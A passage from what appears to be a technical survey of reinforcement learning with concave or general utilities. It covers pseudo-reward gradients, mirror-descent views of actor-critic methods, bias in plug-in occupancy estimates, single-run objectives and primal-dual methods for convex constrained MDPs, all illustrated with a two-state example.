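At p = 0, the slope computed from the outdated rewards has the right sign but is too small. At the optimum it pushes strongly towards staying, and beyond the optimum it has the wrong sign. For an additive objective, a fixed reward would have been correct everywhere.

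The performance difference lemma survives in a weaker form too. With the reward frozen at the current policy, the lemma remains exact for the return under that reward. Because f is concave, the linear approximation never underestimates the gain, so the equality becomes an inequality:

f(λ′) − f(λ) ≤ Σ λ′(s,a) Adv(s,a),

where Adv is the advantage of the old policy under its own pseudo-reward. From p = 0.5 to p = 8/9 the right side is 0.479, while the entropy rises by only 0.219.

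Taking λ′ to be the optimal measure in the inequality bounds the current shortfall, as in the proof for the conditional gradient method. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* takes this approach, reducing the concave problem to a sequence of ordinary ones with policy-dependent rewards. It combines the pseudo-reward formula with natural gradient steps and adds a bonus for poorly explored regions. Because the inequality bounds the change in f only from above, it cannot be used to prove that a step improves the policy. In the additive problem, a positive sum on the right meant a higher return, but here the sum can be positive while f falls.

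With a fixed reward and exact values, a natural gradient step never lowers the return, whatever the step size η. With the entropy's pseudo-reward, a step that is too large can lower the entropy. In the example, starting from p = 0.5, a step with η = 0.1 takes p to 0.92 and raises the entropy from 0.474 to 0.678, but a step with η = 0.2 takes p to 0.993 and lowers the entropy to 0.230. If the pseudo-reward stayed fixed at its starting values, the larger step would raise the return by 1.14.

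### Why actor-critic methods carry over and Q-learning does not

Most practical policy gradient methods are actor-critic methods, which train a policy (the actor) using a learned estimate of its action values or advantages (the critic). In *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic and Scherf argue that on-policy actor-critic methods, which learn from the current policy's own runs, work regardless of the form of the utility. These methods already take small steps, because the map from θ to λ is highly non-convex even when the reward is fixed. Each step uses only a linear approximation of the objective around the current policy. A differentiable f also has such an approximation, with the pseudo-reward as its coefficients.

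Their argument rests on a link to mirror descent, which improves a function step by step while limiting how far each step may go. In the space of occupancy measures, one step from λ chooses the λ′ in Λ that maximises

r·(λ′ − λ) − (1/η) D(λ′, λ).

The function f enters only through r, its gradient at λ. The distance D comes from a convex function Φ, the potential, and measures how far Φ at λ′ lies above its tangent plane at λ. Milosevic and Scherf choose

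Φ(λ) = Σ λ(s,a) ln π(a|s),

where π is the policy that belongs to λ. The tangent plane then has slope ln π(a|s), and the distance works out as

D(λ′, λ) = Σ λ′(s) KL(π′(·|s), π(·|s)).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The sum weights each state by how often the new policy visits it.

Proximal methods such as PPO and its predecessor, trust-region policy optimisation (TRPO), solve or approximate a similar problem, maximising the average advantage of the new policy's actions minus 1/η times the average KL divergence between the two policies. The important difference is that both averages use the old policy's state shares, since the agent has not yet run the new policy. The KL term's arguments are also reversed. Milosevic and Scherf prove that, around the current parameters, the two objectives agree to first order in θ and their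 penalty terms agree to second order.

So the equivalence is local. The advantage term and the linear term r·(λ′ − λ) generally have different second derivatives, because changing the policy also changes the state shares. Milosevic and Scherf note that the literature usually neglects this effect, which also occurs with a fixed reward. A nonlinear f adds another error, which the proposition doesn't address, because even an exact mirror descent step maximises a linear approximation of f. The step with η = 0.2 in the example shows how large this error can be, whereas for an additive objective the linear term equals the gain exactly.

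Milosevic and Scherf's term for these methods, "utility-agnostic", is therefore accurate for the direction of a small step. But the safe length of the step depends on the curvature of f, and a step size that works for a fixed reward may be too large for entropy near the edge of Λ, where the pseudo-reward changes fastest. They require each new policy to stay close to the last, so that the problem remains locally linear, and they leave guarantees of improvement for parameterised policies to future work. Whether a sequence of small steps reaches the global optimum depends on hidden convexity.

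They name Q-learning as the exception. It learns the action values of the optimal policy directly, using an equation that assumes the agent always takes the best next action. With the reward held fixed at the current pseudo-reward, it therefore finds the best response to that reward, which can be far from the optimum for f. The policy gradient formula uses the same pseudo-reward but evaluates only the current policy.

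Q-learning can still serve as the policy player in Zahavy and colleagues' game, because a best response to each fixed reward is enough.

Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, avoid the difficulty by changing the ordinary problem. To a fixed reward they add a bonus for random behaviour, the entropy of the action probabilities in each state, which makes the optimal policy randomise. They prove that for any differentiable f, some fixed reward with the bonus has an optimal policy that comes arbitrarily close to the best value of f. This holds because any policy π that gives every action a positive probability is optimal when the reward is ln π(a|s), since the expected reward and the bonus then cancel in every state under π. In the example, a reward of −0.118 for staying, −2.197 for going and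 zero in B makes p = 8/9 the optimal policy.

This is consistent with the earlier result that no fixed reward can express entropy, because the bonus is a nonlinear function of λ. It also doesn't give a way to find the right reward. Bagatella and colleagues train a family of policies, one for each reward, from recorded data and without a task in mind. When they receive an objective, they search the family for the policy with the best estimated f. This avoids both the gradient and the mixture of policies, but the theorem only proves that a good policy exists in an ideal family, and the search is approximate.

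Mirror descent also allows the distance D to be changed to suit the problem. Milosevic and Scherf's Hessian policy gradient multiplies the gradient of f by the inverse of a matrix of second derivatives of the potential Φ with respect to θ. With the potential above, this is the Fisher information matrix and the step is the natural gradient. To handle a constraint g(λ) ≤ 0, they add −β ln(−g(λ)) to the potential. If the limit in the example is d ≤ 0.5, the second derivative of the added term with respect to d is β/(0.5 − d)², which is 100β at d = 0.4 and 10,000β at d = 0.49. A policy near the limit therefore takes much smaller steps towards it.

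Milosevic and Scherf state that such steps keep the policy strictly inside the limit, citing a 2004 paper on continuous gradient flows, but a step of finite length can still cross the barrier. They tested the method on a 5 × 5 grid, where two policies had to behave as differently as possible while their mixture stayed within 0.1 bits of a given policy's behaviour. The Hessian method came close to the best solution and did better than plain gradient steps on the Lagrangian. The problem was small enough to compute the matrix of second derivatives by automatic differentiation, which would be much harder for a large network.

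## Estimating the occupancy measure from samples, 2021 to 2026

To use the frozen-reward formula with most nonlinear objectives, the agent must first estimate λ from its own runs. This estimate is noisy, and a nonlinear function of a noisy estimate is usually biased, even when the estimate itself is unbiased. In a large state space, estimating λ by counting visits also takes an enormous number of runs.

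### The plug-in estimator

In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues estimate everything from sampled runs. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, write out the same estimator for the normalised λ. The agent collects n runs of H steps with its current policy and then takes three steps:

1. Each time a run is at (s,a) at step t, it adds (1−γ)γᵗ/n to the entry for (s,a). The result is an estimate λ̂.
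2. It computes the gradient of f at λ̂, which is the estimated pseudo-reward.
3. It applies REINFORCE to the runs, with the estimated pseudo-reward as the reward.

Statisticians call this a plug-in estimator, because it puts λ̂ where the formula asks for λ.

In the two-state example at p = 0.5, a run that stays twice and then goes has λ̂(A) = 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = 0.271, and a run that goes at once has λ̂(A) = 0.1. The average over all runs is 0.182, which equals the true share d. Cutting runs off after H steps loses a fraction γᴴ of the total share, which is 12 per cent at H = 20 and 0.003 per cent at H = 100. So with long enough runs λ̂ is almost unbiased, and the bias appears in step 2.

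The simplest nonlinear function shows how. Suppose the agent needs d², which is 0.033 at p = 0.5. It could end each run with probability 0.1 after every step and note whether the last step was in A, which gives one visit drawn from λ. The fraction of n such visits that fall in A has mean d and variance d(1−d)/n. The mean of a square is the square of the mean plus the variance, so the squared fraction has mean

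0.033 + 0.149/n.

With ten visits, the agent's estimate of d² averages 0.048, which is 45 per cent too high. Counting every step of each run, as the plug-in estimator does, lowers the variance, and the estimate from n complete runs then averages 0.033 + 0.011/n. The bias shrinks as n grows, but averaging many small-batch estimates does not remove it.

The gradient estimate is also biased. At p = 0.5, the slope of the entropy depends on the difference between the two pseudo-rewards, ln((1−d)/d) = 1.504. An agent that computes this difference from a single run gets 2.197 if it goes at once and 0.990 if it stays twice, and the average over all runs is 1.63. Multiplying the single-run difference by an independent REINFORCE estimate gives an average slope in θ of 0.122, while the true slope is 0.112.

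If the same single run is used to estimate both factors, the average estimated slope is only 0.0006. A run that happens to stay long in A gives a large positive estimate of the effect of staying, but it also gives a high estimate of A's occupancy, and so a low or even negative estimate of A's pseudo-reward. These correlated errors cancel almost the whole slope here. In a batch of n runs the correlation falls as 1/n, and with 100 runs the total bias is about 1 per cent of the slope.

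Zhang and colleagues avoid the correlation by computing each gradient sample with a pseudo-reward from an earlier iteration, so the two factors come from different runs. The pseudo-reward is therefore slightly outdated. Wolf and colleagues use one batch for both factors, state that the resulting gradient is biased, and account for the bias in their convergence proof.

### Estimating the constraint

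A constrained method also needs the value g(λ) to determine how far the multiplier or penalty should rise. The plug-in estimate g(λ̂) has the same bias as d² above. By Jensen's inequality, it is too high on average when g is convex. An ordinary CMDP does not have this bias because its costs are linear in λ.

The bias can be larger than the limit. Suppose the constraint requires (d − d₀)² ≤ 0.01, where d₀ = 0.182 is the share of time that a known safe policy spends in A. The safe policy's true squared distance is zero, but its estimate from ten sampled visits is 0.015 on average. The constraint therefore appears violated, and the multiplier would rise even though the policy satisfies the constraint.

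The effect is worse in large spaces. For n independent visits, the squared distance ‖λ̂ − λ₀‖² exceeds the true squared distance ‖λ − λ₀‖² by (1 − ‖λ‖²)/n on average, which is close to 1/n when the agent spreads its time over many state-action pairs. Suppose two policies each spread their time evenly over 100,000 pairs, with no pair in common. Their true squared distance is only 0.00002. Estimating one policy's occupancy measure from 1,000 independent visits adds a bias of about 0.001, which is 50 times the true value.

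The Fenchel conjugate offers a way round. In the identity

g(λ) = max over w of (w·λ − g*(w)),

the expression in brackets is linear in λ for a fixed w, so replacing λ with λ̂ causes no bias. For d² the expression is wd − w²/4, and the best w is 2d. With w = 0.364 its average over samples is 0.033, as it should be. The agent must choose w without looking at the sample on which it evaluates the expression. If it picks the w that maximises the sampled expression, it gets the square of the sampled share again, bias included.

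In practice the agent adjusts w gradually during training, as the cost player does in Zahavy and colleagues' game. When w lags behind the policy, the resulting value is too low, by (w/2 − d)² in the example. For a safety limit, this is more dangerous than the error in the plug-in value, which errs on the side of caution. The vector w also has one entry for each state-action pair unless g depends only on a few totals. When g is a sum of squares, a simpler remedy is to multiply the estimates from two independent batches, because the average of a product of independent estimates is the product of their averages.

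### Pairs that the agent never visited

Entropy fails differently, because its pseudo-reward, −ln λ(s) − 1, is infinite at any state with a sample count of zero. At p = 0.5 the agent spends 18 per cent of its time in A, but a sample of ten visits includes none to A about one time in seven.

If the agent uses the same batch to estimate the occupancy measure and the gradient, no infinite value enters the gradient, because REINFORCE only uses the pseudo-reward at state-action pairs that the batch visited. Separate batches avoid correlation between the two estimates, but they make smoothing necessary, because a run can reach a pair that the counting batch missed, where the pseudo-reward can be infinite.

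The usual smoothing adds a small constant τ inside the logarithm, as Hazan and colleagues did. In *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Lin, Magd and Vaswani use −(λ+τ) ln(λ+τ) for each state-action pair, so the pseudo-reward never exceeds −ln τ − 1, which is 5.9 at τ = 0.001. The pseudo-reward then changes with λ at a rate of at most L = 1/τ, or 1,000, and L appears in every bound on the estimation error. By this limit, an error of 0.01 in λ(s,a) can shift the pseudo-reward by up to 10, though the actual shift is 2.4 when the true λ(s,a) is zero. A larger τ makes the pseudo-reward less sensitive to estimation error but changes the objective. Zhang and colleagues used a constant of 0.125 inside the logarithm in their one test with a nonlinear objective.

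### Reusing runs from the previous policy

How many runs does counting take? Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2024), in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, bound the error in f. If f changes by at most L times the sum of the absolute changes in λ, then with probability 1−δ

|f(λ̂) − f(λ)| ≤ L ( √(2·S·A·ln(2H/δ)/n) + 2γᴴ ),

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. For the navigation task with 200,000 pairs, L = 1, H = 100 and δ = 0.05, bringing the square root down to 0.1 takes about 330 million runs, and the agent needs a new estimate after every policy update. The bound is a worst case, but the growth with S·A is real for any method that treats each pair separately.

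Consecutive policies are almost the same, and so are their occupancy measures. Zhang and colleagues exploit this with variance reduction, a technique from stochastic optimisation. Their algorithm, TSIVR-PG, starts each epoch with a large batch of N runs. Each later update uses a small batch of B runs to estimate how much the occupancy measure λ has changed since the previous update, and adds that change to the old estimate. It estimates the gradient the same way.

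The algorithm estimates a change using only runs of the new policy. It multiplies each visit by an importance weight, which is the old policy's probability of the actions so far divided by the new policy's. Suppose p moves from 0.5 to 0.51. A run of the new policy that stays twice spends a share 0.271 in A, and reweighting for the old policy gives 0.264, so the estimated change is 0.007. For a run that goes at once, the estimated change is −0.002. The true change is 0.003. These differences vary far less from run to run than the shares themselves, so a small batch is enough.

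The weights are products of many ratios and can grow without bound if the two policies differ much. Earlier variance-reduced methods for additive rewards assumed that the weights have bounded variance at every iteration, a condition nobody can check in advance. Zhang and colleagues instead limit the length of each step in θ, which keeps every weight at or below e, about 2.72.

For a smooth f, concave or not, the method provably finds a point where the gradient is of order ε with about 1/ε³ samples, while REINFORCE with ordinary batches needs about 1/ε⁴. If f is also concave and θ can represent every policy, the count falls to about 1/ε², and the bound then applies to the shortfall from the global optimum at the end of the last epoch. For ε = 0.1, up to constants that the theory leaves unspecified, N = 100, B = 10 and each epoch has ten updates, so four epochs use 760 runs. The count is lower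 under the extra assumptions because every epoch removes a constant fraction of the remaining shortfall, so the number of epochs grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

The extra assumptions include the demanding requirement that, around every θ, a small move in λ corresponds to a move in θ at most a fixed multiple as long. In the two-state example with the softmax parameter, a small change in d at θ = −5 corresponds to a change in θ about 1,650 times as large, and this ratio grows without limit as θ falls further. The condition can hold in this example only if the parameters stay bounded.

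In experiments on an 8 × 8 Frozen Lake grid with an ordinary reward, the shortfall fell in proportion to the number of runs raised to a fitted power of −0.496, compared with −0.5 in theory. On the same grid, the method did better than Hazan and colleagues' algorithm for a nonlinear objective, a sum of smoothed logarithms of the state shares. The test did not include larger state spaces because the algorithm still stores one number for every state-action pair.

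### Fitting a model of λ

*Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2023), by Barakat and co-workers, simplified the variance reduction. Its algorithm has a single loop, so it no longer restarts with a large batch, and its normalised steps have a preset length, which keeps consecutive policies close. For large spaces, it represents the occupancy measure as a weighted sum of known features instead of a table, λ(s,a) ≈ φ(s,a)·ω, and fits the weights ω by least squares. Each policy update uses the pseudo-reward from the previous iteration, as in Zhang and colleagues' method.

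That version also makes explicit that the gradient estimate needs the pseudo-reward only at the pairs that the sampled runs visit, an observation that every later method relies on. An agent that can evaluate its model of λ at any given pair therefore never needs the whole vector. A batch of 50 runs of 100 steps each requires at most 5,000 evaluations, however many pairs the space has.

A linear fit can produce values of λ that aren't positive, which is a problem for entropy. In the 2025 paper, Barakat and colleagues replace least squares with maximum likelihood. The agent samples states from its policy's state distribution and picks, from a parametric family, the distribution p that gives those states the highest average log-probability. It knows its policy π, so it only has to model the states, and its estimate for a state-action pair is p(s)·π(a|s). The family can be a softmax over states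 whose scores come from a neural network, or a mixture of Gaussians when the states are continuous. A softmax gives every state a positive probability, so the entropy's pseudo-reward stays finite even at states missing from the sample.

The standard methods for learning action values, which minimise the error in a Bellman equation, do not carry over easily to λ because, as Barakat and colleagues point out, the two recursions run in opposite directions. The value of a state depends on the states that follow it, which an agent samples by acting. The share of time spent in a state depends, through the flow equations, on the states that lead into it, which an agent cannot sample from the environment.

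They show that the error in the fitted λ grows with the number of parameters in the family, not with the number of states and actions. They use this to guarantee near-stationary points for general f and near-optimal policies for concave f. The family still has to contain a good approximation to the true λ. For states made of thirty yes-or-no features, a softmax with one weight per feature needs only thirty parameters, but it treats the features as independent. If a policy only ever switches on two features together, the fitted λ would be badly wrong, and more data would not correct it. Barakat and colleagues tested the method on learning from demonstrations, in discrete and continuous environments, and found that it scaled better than counting. Wolf and colleagues also use a maximum-likelihood model in their continuous control tasks, but keep counting for the finite case that their theory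 covers.

### Known features and reused data

Lin and colleagues need no such family, because they assume structure in the environment itself. In a bilinear MDP, the transition probabilities have the form

P(s′|s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀ M ψ(s′),

where the agent knows the feature lists φ and ψ and only the matrix M is unknown. Runs have a fixed length of H steps without discounting, and λ_h denotes the distribution over pairs at step h. Substituting the formula into the flow equations gives

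λ_h(s,a) = π_h(a|s) · ω_{h−1}ᵀ M ψ(s),

where ω_{h−1} is the average of φ over the pairs that the policy visits at step h−1. The agent therefore has to estimate one short vector per step and one matrix, however many states there are.

In the on-policy version of the algorithm, the agent collects a fresh batch of runs after every update and averages the features over it to get ω. Reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² updates with 1/ε² runs per update, or 1/ε⁴ runs in total. The algorithm adds a bonus for poorly explored directions, so it doesn't need the usual assumption that the starting states already cover the environment.

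The off-policy version collects only one run per update and reuses all the earlier ones. Those runs came from other policies, so averaging their features would estimate the wrong ω. Lin and colleagues instead use a function g(s), the expected feature at a later step h when the agent is in state s now and follows the current policy. This is a value function whose only reward is the feature φ at step h, so it obeys the usual forward recursion. The agent can fit it by regression on transitions from any policy, working back from step h to the start, and then average it over the starting states to get ω. This avoids the backward recursion that Barakat and colleagues had identified as the difficulty.

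This reduces the number of runs to order 1/ε², the same order as for additive rewards with comparable features. Each policy now depends on data that later estimates reuse, so the estimates must be accurate for every policy that could arise. Natural gradient steps can produce increasingly complicated policies, so after each step the algorithm projects the policy back onto a fixed class, such as softmax policies with linear scores. The result therefore holds only up to a projection error, which remains however many runs the agent collects.

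An extension covers linear MDPs, where ψ is unknown and each next state has its own unknown vector. The agent stores vectors only for states in its data, because the regression estimate is zero for every state it has never reached. The order remains 1/ε².

All three results require a smooth utility and coordinate separability, meaning that the pseudo-reward for a pair depends only on λ at that pair. Without separability, evaluating the model only at visited pairs does not help, because each pseudo-reward also needs other entries of λ. Linear rewards, squared distance to an expert and the smoothed entropy of state-action shares satisfy the condition. The entropy of state shares does not, because its pseudo-reward involves all the actions in a state. Lin and colleagues allow a bounded number of such entries, which multiplies L by that number. The smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix fails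 the condition entirely.

In constrained problems, a Lagrangian f − μg with a fixed multiplier μ is separable whenever f and g are. A quadratic penalty on the total cost V_c is not separable, because its pseudo-reward depends on V_c and hence on every entry of λ. But V_c is a single number that is easy to estimate. The separability condition is therefore sufficient for the proof but excludes some objectives that are easy in practice.

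The on-policy bound contains H⁸ and (L+G)⁴, where G limits the size of the pseudo-rewards. For entropy, L is 1/τ, where τ is the smoothing constant. Once L is much larger than G, halving τ multiplies the on-policy bound by about 16 and the off-policy bound by about 4.

| Method | Estimate of λ | Samples for error ε | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2021 | counts, corrected with importance weights | 1/ε³ to a stationary point, 1/ε² to the optimum | smooth f; for the optimum also concave f and rich, well-behaved parameters |
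| Barakat and colleagues, 2025 | parametric distribution fitted by likelihood | grows with the model, not the state space | samples from the policy's state distribution, a suitable family |
| Lin and colleagues, on-policy | average features and a fitted transition matrix | 1/ε⁴ | bilinear MDP, known features, concave, smooth and separable f |
| Lin and colleagues, off-policy | regression on all past runs | 1/ε², up to a projection error | as above or a linear MDP, and a limited policy class |

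### What one run experiences

All these methods try to get from λ̂ to λ. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether f(λ) is the right target in the first place. The measure λ is an average over infinitely many runs. A trading strategy runs once in the real market, and a robot trained in simulation may have to succeed on its first attempt. What matters then is the average of f over what single runs produce,

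F_n(π) = E[ f(λ̂_n) ],

where λ̂_n is the visit count from n runs. For a linear f this equals f(λ) for every n, so the distinction never mattered for ordinary returns. For a concave f, Jensen's inequality makes F_n at most f(λ). The difference is exactly the bias of the plug-in estimator. What an algorithm designer regards as an error in measuring f(λ) is, for a user with only n runs, the part of the objective that f(λ) leaves out.

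The entropy goal in the two-state example shows how much can depend on this.

| Policy | Entropy of λ | Average entropy of a single run |
|---|---|---|
| Draw "always stay" (4/9) or "go at once" (5/9) at the start | 0.693 | 0.18 |
| Stay with probability 8/9 at every step | 0.693 | 0.53 |
| Stay six times, then go | 0.692 | 0.692 |

The three policies have nearly the same value under the standard objective f(λ), but their values differ widely under the single-run objective F₁. The best of the three under F₁ is deterministic, but its actions depend on the number of steps taken as well as the state. Policies that depend only on the current state are sufficient for optimizing f(λ) but not F₁.

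Mutti and colleagues found the same pattern in three small finite-length problems, on exploration, risk-averse investment and imitation. In the exploration problem, with runs of six steps, the best policy for a single run reached the maximum entropy every time, while the policy that was optimal for f(λ) fell short in some runs. They also bound the loss from optimising f(λ) instead of F_n by 4LT√(2S ln(4T/δ)/n), for S states and runs of T steps. With three states, six steps, L = 1, δ = 0.05 and a thousand runs, the bound is 4.6, although a utility with L = 1 can vary by at most 2. The bound is therefore uninformative at this size, and the evidence comes from the three problems.

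Santos and colleagues supply a bound from the other side. If f is strongly concave with constant c, meaning that it curves at least as much as −(c/2)‖x‖², then

f(λ) − F_K(π) ≥ (c/2K) · Σ Var[λ̂(s,a)],

where K is the number of runs and the variances are those of the count from a single run. For the policy p = 8/9 and one run, the right side is 0.07 and the true gap is 0.16. The gap closes as 1/K, and it is zero for a policy whose runs all look alike, as when the agent stays six times and then goes.

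Mutti and colleagues had suggested that the gap fades in infinitely long runs. Santos and colleagues show that this depends on how time is weighted. Under the long-run average, if every policy leads to a single group of states that the process keeps revisiting, all runs of a policy eventually spend the same share of time in each state, and the gap is zero for any bounded, continuous f. If a run can end up in one of several such groups, the gap remains. For example, suppose the agent moves from the start into one of two absorbing states with probability 1/2 each, and f is minus the sum of the squared state shares. Averaged over runs, time is split evenly between the two states, so f(λ) = −0.5, but each run spends all its time in one state and scores −1. With discounting, the gap persists even in infinitely long runs because early steps carry much of the weight (at γ = 0.9, the first ten carry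 65 per cent). Santos and colleagues credit the basic observation for long-run averages to a 1970 book by Derman.

The right objective depends on the use. If an explorer pools the data from a thousand runs to train a model, the pooled coverage matters, so f(λ) is very nearly the right objective. The same is true for the electricity company that controls thousands of water heaters, because it has thousands of runs at once. A policy for a single vehicle or patient has no such set of runs to average over, so even a linear constraint, which limits only the average, may be inadequate. The policy p = 8/9, which is optimal for the budget of 5 units, uses 5 units on average but more than 5 in 49 per cent of its runs. An agent that stays five times and then goes uses 4.7 units in every run but earns 6 per cent less reward.

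### Adding the past to the state

If the score depends on the whole run, the state can record the run. Mutti and colleagues define an extended MDP whose states are complete histories and whose only reward comes at the end, equal to f of that history's visit counts. This reward is fixed, so the extended problem is an ordinary MDP, and the Bellman recursion and the original policy gradient theorem hold again. However, the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the run.

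*Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) shows that in the discounted case the agent needs only a running total of its discounted visits, not their order. Cutting the run off after H steps adds an error of at most 8Lγᴴ. The running total is easier to update and store than a history, but the number of possible totals still grows combinatorially.

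The single-run problem is NP-hard, so compression cannot remove the difficulty in general. The proof uses a reduction from subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some numbers in a given list of whole numbers add up to a target k. The agent passes through one state per number and chooses whether to include that number, and the loss is the squared difference between the chosen sum and k. Some policy has zero loss in a single run exactly when the subset-sum problem has a solution. Under the standard objective, the same instance is trivial whenever k is at most the sum of all the numbers, because the agent can include every number with the same probability, set so that the average sum is k. The standard problem is convex because the agent can average over runs whose individual sums differ from k.

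Santos and colleagues therefore plan only for the current situation. At each step, their agent runs 4,000 simulations using Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. On Frozen Lake with an entropy objective, its loss was 0.40, compared with 0.48 for the policy that is optimal for f(λ) and 0.51 for random actions. The planner did better in eight of nine tests and tied in the ninth, which was imitation in a taxi-driving task. The planner needs a simulator of the environment, and its table of running totals becomes unwieldy in large spaces.

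Many objectives depend on a run only through a few totals, so the state needs to track only those totals. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) studies agents with several rewards and adds the rewards collected so far to the state. In its two-step example, the agent chooses among three actions, and a pair of returns is scored by the sum of their logarithms, which is largest when their product is largest. Choosing between two of the actions with equal probability gives average returns whose product is 25, but the product in every run is 9. The third action gives a product of 16 in every run. Mixing the two actions is therefore better for a user who repeats the task many times, while the third action is better for a user who performs it once.

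Kim and colleagues also spread the final score over the steps, so that the agent gets a signal at every step and not only at the end. If R is the total reward so far, r is the reward for the current step and F is the score function, the step earns F(R + r) − F(R), and these amounts add up to F of the final total. With F(R) = R² and a reward of 1 per step, the first three steps earn 1, 3 and 5, which add up to 3² = 9.

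The objective is G(E[F(R)]), where the nonlinear function F produces the scores and the concave function G is applied to their expected values. If the state is enlarged to carry the running total, this objective is concave in the occupancy measure λ of the enlarged state space, and linear flow equations define the feasible set. A limit on the probability that a run exceeds its budget also becomes a linear constraint on λ, since it depends only on how often runs end with a total above the budget. Requirements on single runs can therefore enter a convex CMDP. The running total is usually continuous, so the agent needs function approximation for λ even when the original environment is a small grid.

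## Convex constraints, duality and the primal-dual method, 2022 to 2024

The pseudo-reward gives the gradient of any smooth function of λ, but following that gradient does not keep a policy within a constraint. In a linear CMDP, a primal-dual method does this by adjusting a Lagrange multiplier on the constraint while the policy learns. Ying and colleagues extended the method to concave objectives and convex constraints in work that first appeared in 2022. The extension needed new arguments, beyond the linear theory, to show that a single multiplier is enough and that gradient steps make progress.

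In a small example of safe exploration, the agent in the two-state process maximises the entropy of its state shares but may spend at most 30 per cent of its time in A, so g(λ) = d − 0.3. Entropy increases with d up to 0.5, the optimum without the limit, so the constrained optimum is d = 0.3, with p = 20/27 (about 0.741). Its entropy is 0.611, compared with 0.693 without the limit.

### Why a single price is enough

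Slater's condition requires some policy to satisfy the constraint strictly, meaning that its occupancy measure λ̃ has g(λ̃) ≤ −ξ for some ξ > 0. In the example, the policy that goes at once has d = 0.1, so ξ = 0.2. When the constraint limits the distance from a known safe policy, that policy satisfies the constraint strictly.

Strong duality then holds, meaning that for some multiplier μ* ≥ 0, the largest value of the Lagrangian f(λ) − μ*g(λ) over all policies equals the constrained optimum f*. The problem is not convex in θ, so the standard proof does not apply directly. Ying and colleagues assume that the policies θ can express come arbitrarily close to every point of Λ, which lets them work in λ, where the problem is convex.

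1. Collect all pairs (u, v) for which some λ in Λ has g(λ) ≤ u and f(λ) ≥ v. Each pair records a limit u and a value v that some policy can achieve under it. The set of pairs is convex, because mixing two measures gives at most the average g and at least the average f.
2. The pair (0, f*) lies on the edge of this set, since no policy within the limit does better than f*. A straight line through an edge point of a convex set can keep the whole set on one side. So there are numbers α ≥ 0 and β ≥ 0, not both zero, with βv − αu ≤ βf* for every pair.
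3. If β were zero, every pair would have u ≥ 0, but the Slater policy has u = −ξ. So β is positive. Dividing by β and writing μ* = α/β gives f(λ) − μ*g(λ) ≤ f* for every λ in Λ.
4. For any price μ ≥ 0, the constrained optimum λ* has f(λ*) − μg(λ*) ≥ f*, because g(λ*) ≤ 0. The maximum of the Lagrangian is therefore never below f*, and at μ* it equals f*.

Putting the Slater policy into the inequality of step 3 gives a bound on the price:

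μ* ≤ (f* − f(λ̃))/ξ.

In the example, the bound is (0.611 − 0.325)/0.2 = 1.43. The optimal multiplier is the slope of the entropy at d = 0.3, which is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847, so loosening the cap from 0.30 to 0.31 raises the best achievable entropy by about 0.008. The multiplier also depends on how the designer writes the constraint. For example, (d − 0.1)² ≤ 0.04 allows exactly the same policies, but its multiplier is 2.12.

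At μ = 0.847, the Lagrangian has a single maximum, at d = 0.3, because entropy is strictly concave in d. The multiplier therefore determines the policy, unlike in the linear budget problem, where every policy had the same Lagrangian value at the correct multiplier.

The proof needs all of Λ. Suppose that in the budget problem the agent could express only the two deterministic policies. The best one within the budget earns 1, but the minimum over prices of the Lagrangian's maximum is still 5. A policy network too small to cover Λ can leave a gap of this kind, and then no price leads to the constrained optimum.

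### The algorithm

Ying and colleagues call their method the primal-dual projected gradient algorithm, or PDPG. Its inputs are a starting policy θ, a starting price μ (zero in the theorems), two step sizes η₁ and η₂, a batch size n and a run length K. Each iteration has five steps:

1. Collect n runs of K steps with the current policy.
2. Count the discounted visits to get the estimate λ̂, and from it compute the pseudo-reward r̂ = ∇f(λ̂) − μ∇g(λ̂) and the constraint value ĝ = g(λ̂).
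3. Apply REINFORCE to the same runs, with r̂ as the reward, to estimate the gradient of the Lagrangian in θ.
4. Move θ by η₁ times this estimate, and project it back onto the allowed set of parameters if it has left.
5. Replace μ by μ + η₂ĝ, kept between 0 and C₀.

The multiplier is capped at C₀ = 1 + (M_F − f(λ̃))/ξ, where M_F is an upper bound on |f|. By the bound above, C₀ is at least μ* + 1, and the convergence proof uses the extra 1. With several constraints, each has its own multiplier and cap.

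For a linear problem, r̂ is r − μc and the algorithm is the ordinary primal-dual gradient method. In the convex problem, both parts of the pseudo-reward change with the policy, and the multiplier μ changes as well. The estimate ĝ also has the plug-in bias that makes a convex constraint look more violated than it is. Ying and colleagues suggest computing g through its Fenchel conjugate instead.

Suppose training in the example starts at θ = 0, where p = 0.5 and d = 0.182, with the multiplier μ = 0. The policy is within the limit, so μ stays at zero and the entropy's pseudo-reward pushes the agent towards staying. Once d passes 0.3, μ begins to rise, which lowers the pseudo-reward in A. At d = 0.3 and μ = 0.847, the pseudo-reward is −0.643 in both states, so the gradient is zero, and the constraint holds with equality.

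With exact gradients, η₁ = 5 and η₂ = 0.5, the error near this point eventually shrinks by about 14 per cent per iteration. In the budget problem, with f = d and the limit d ≤ 0.5, the same step sizes make a small error grow by 6 per cent per iteration. The curvature of the entropy damps the oscillations in the policy and the dual variable, but a linear objective has no curvature in λ to damp them.

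### An upper bound where the proof needs a lower one

The convergence proof for the natural gradient method in a linear CMDP uses the performance difference lemma to calculate the exact gain from each step, then sums these gains.

With a concave Lagrangian, the lemma gives only an upper bound on the gain instead of an equality, so this proof fails. In the unconstrained entropy problem, for example, the predicted gain of moving p from 0 to 1 is 1.98, but the entropy falls from 0.325 to zero.

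The same bound, applied to the optimal policy, still limits the current shortfall, which is what a convergence proof needs. For policies described directly by their action probabilities, Ying and colleagues obtain the same gradient domination as in the additive problem:

L(π*) − L(π) ≤ M · G(π).

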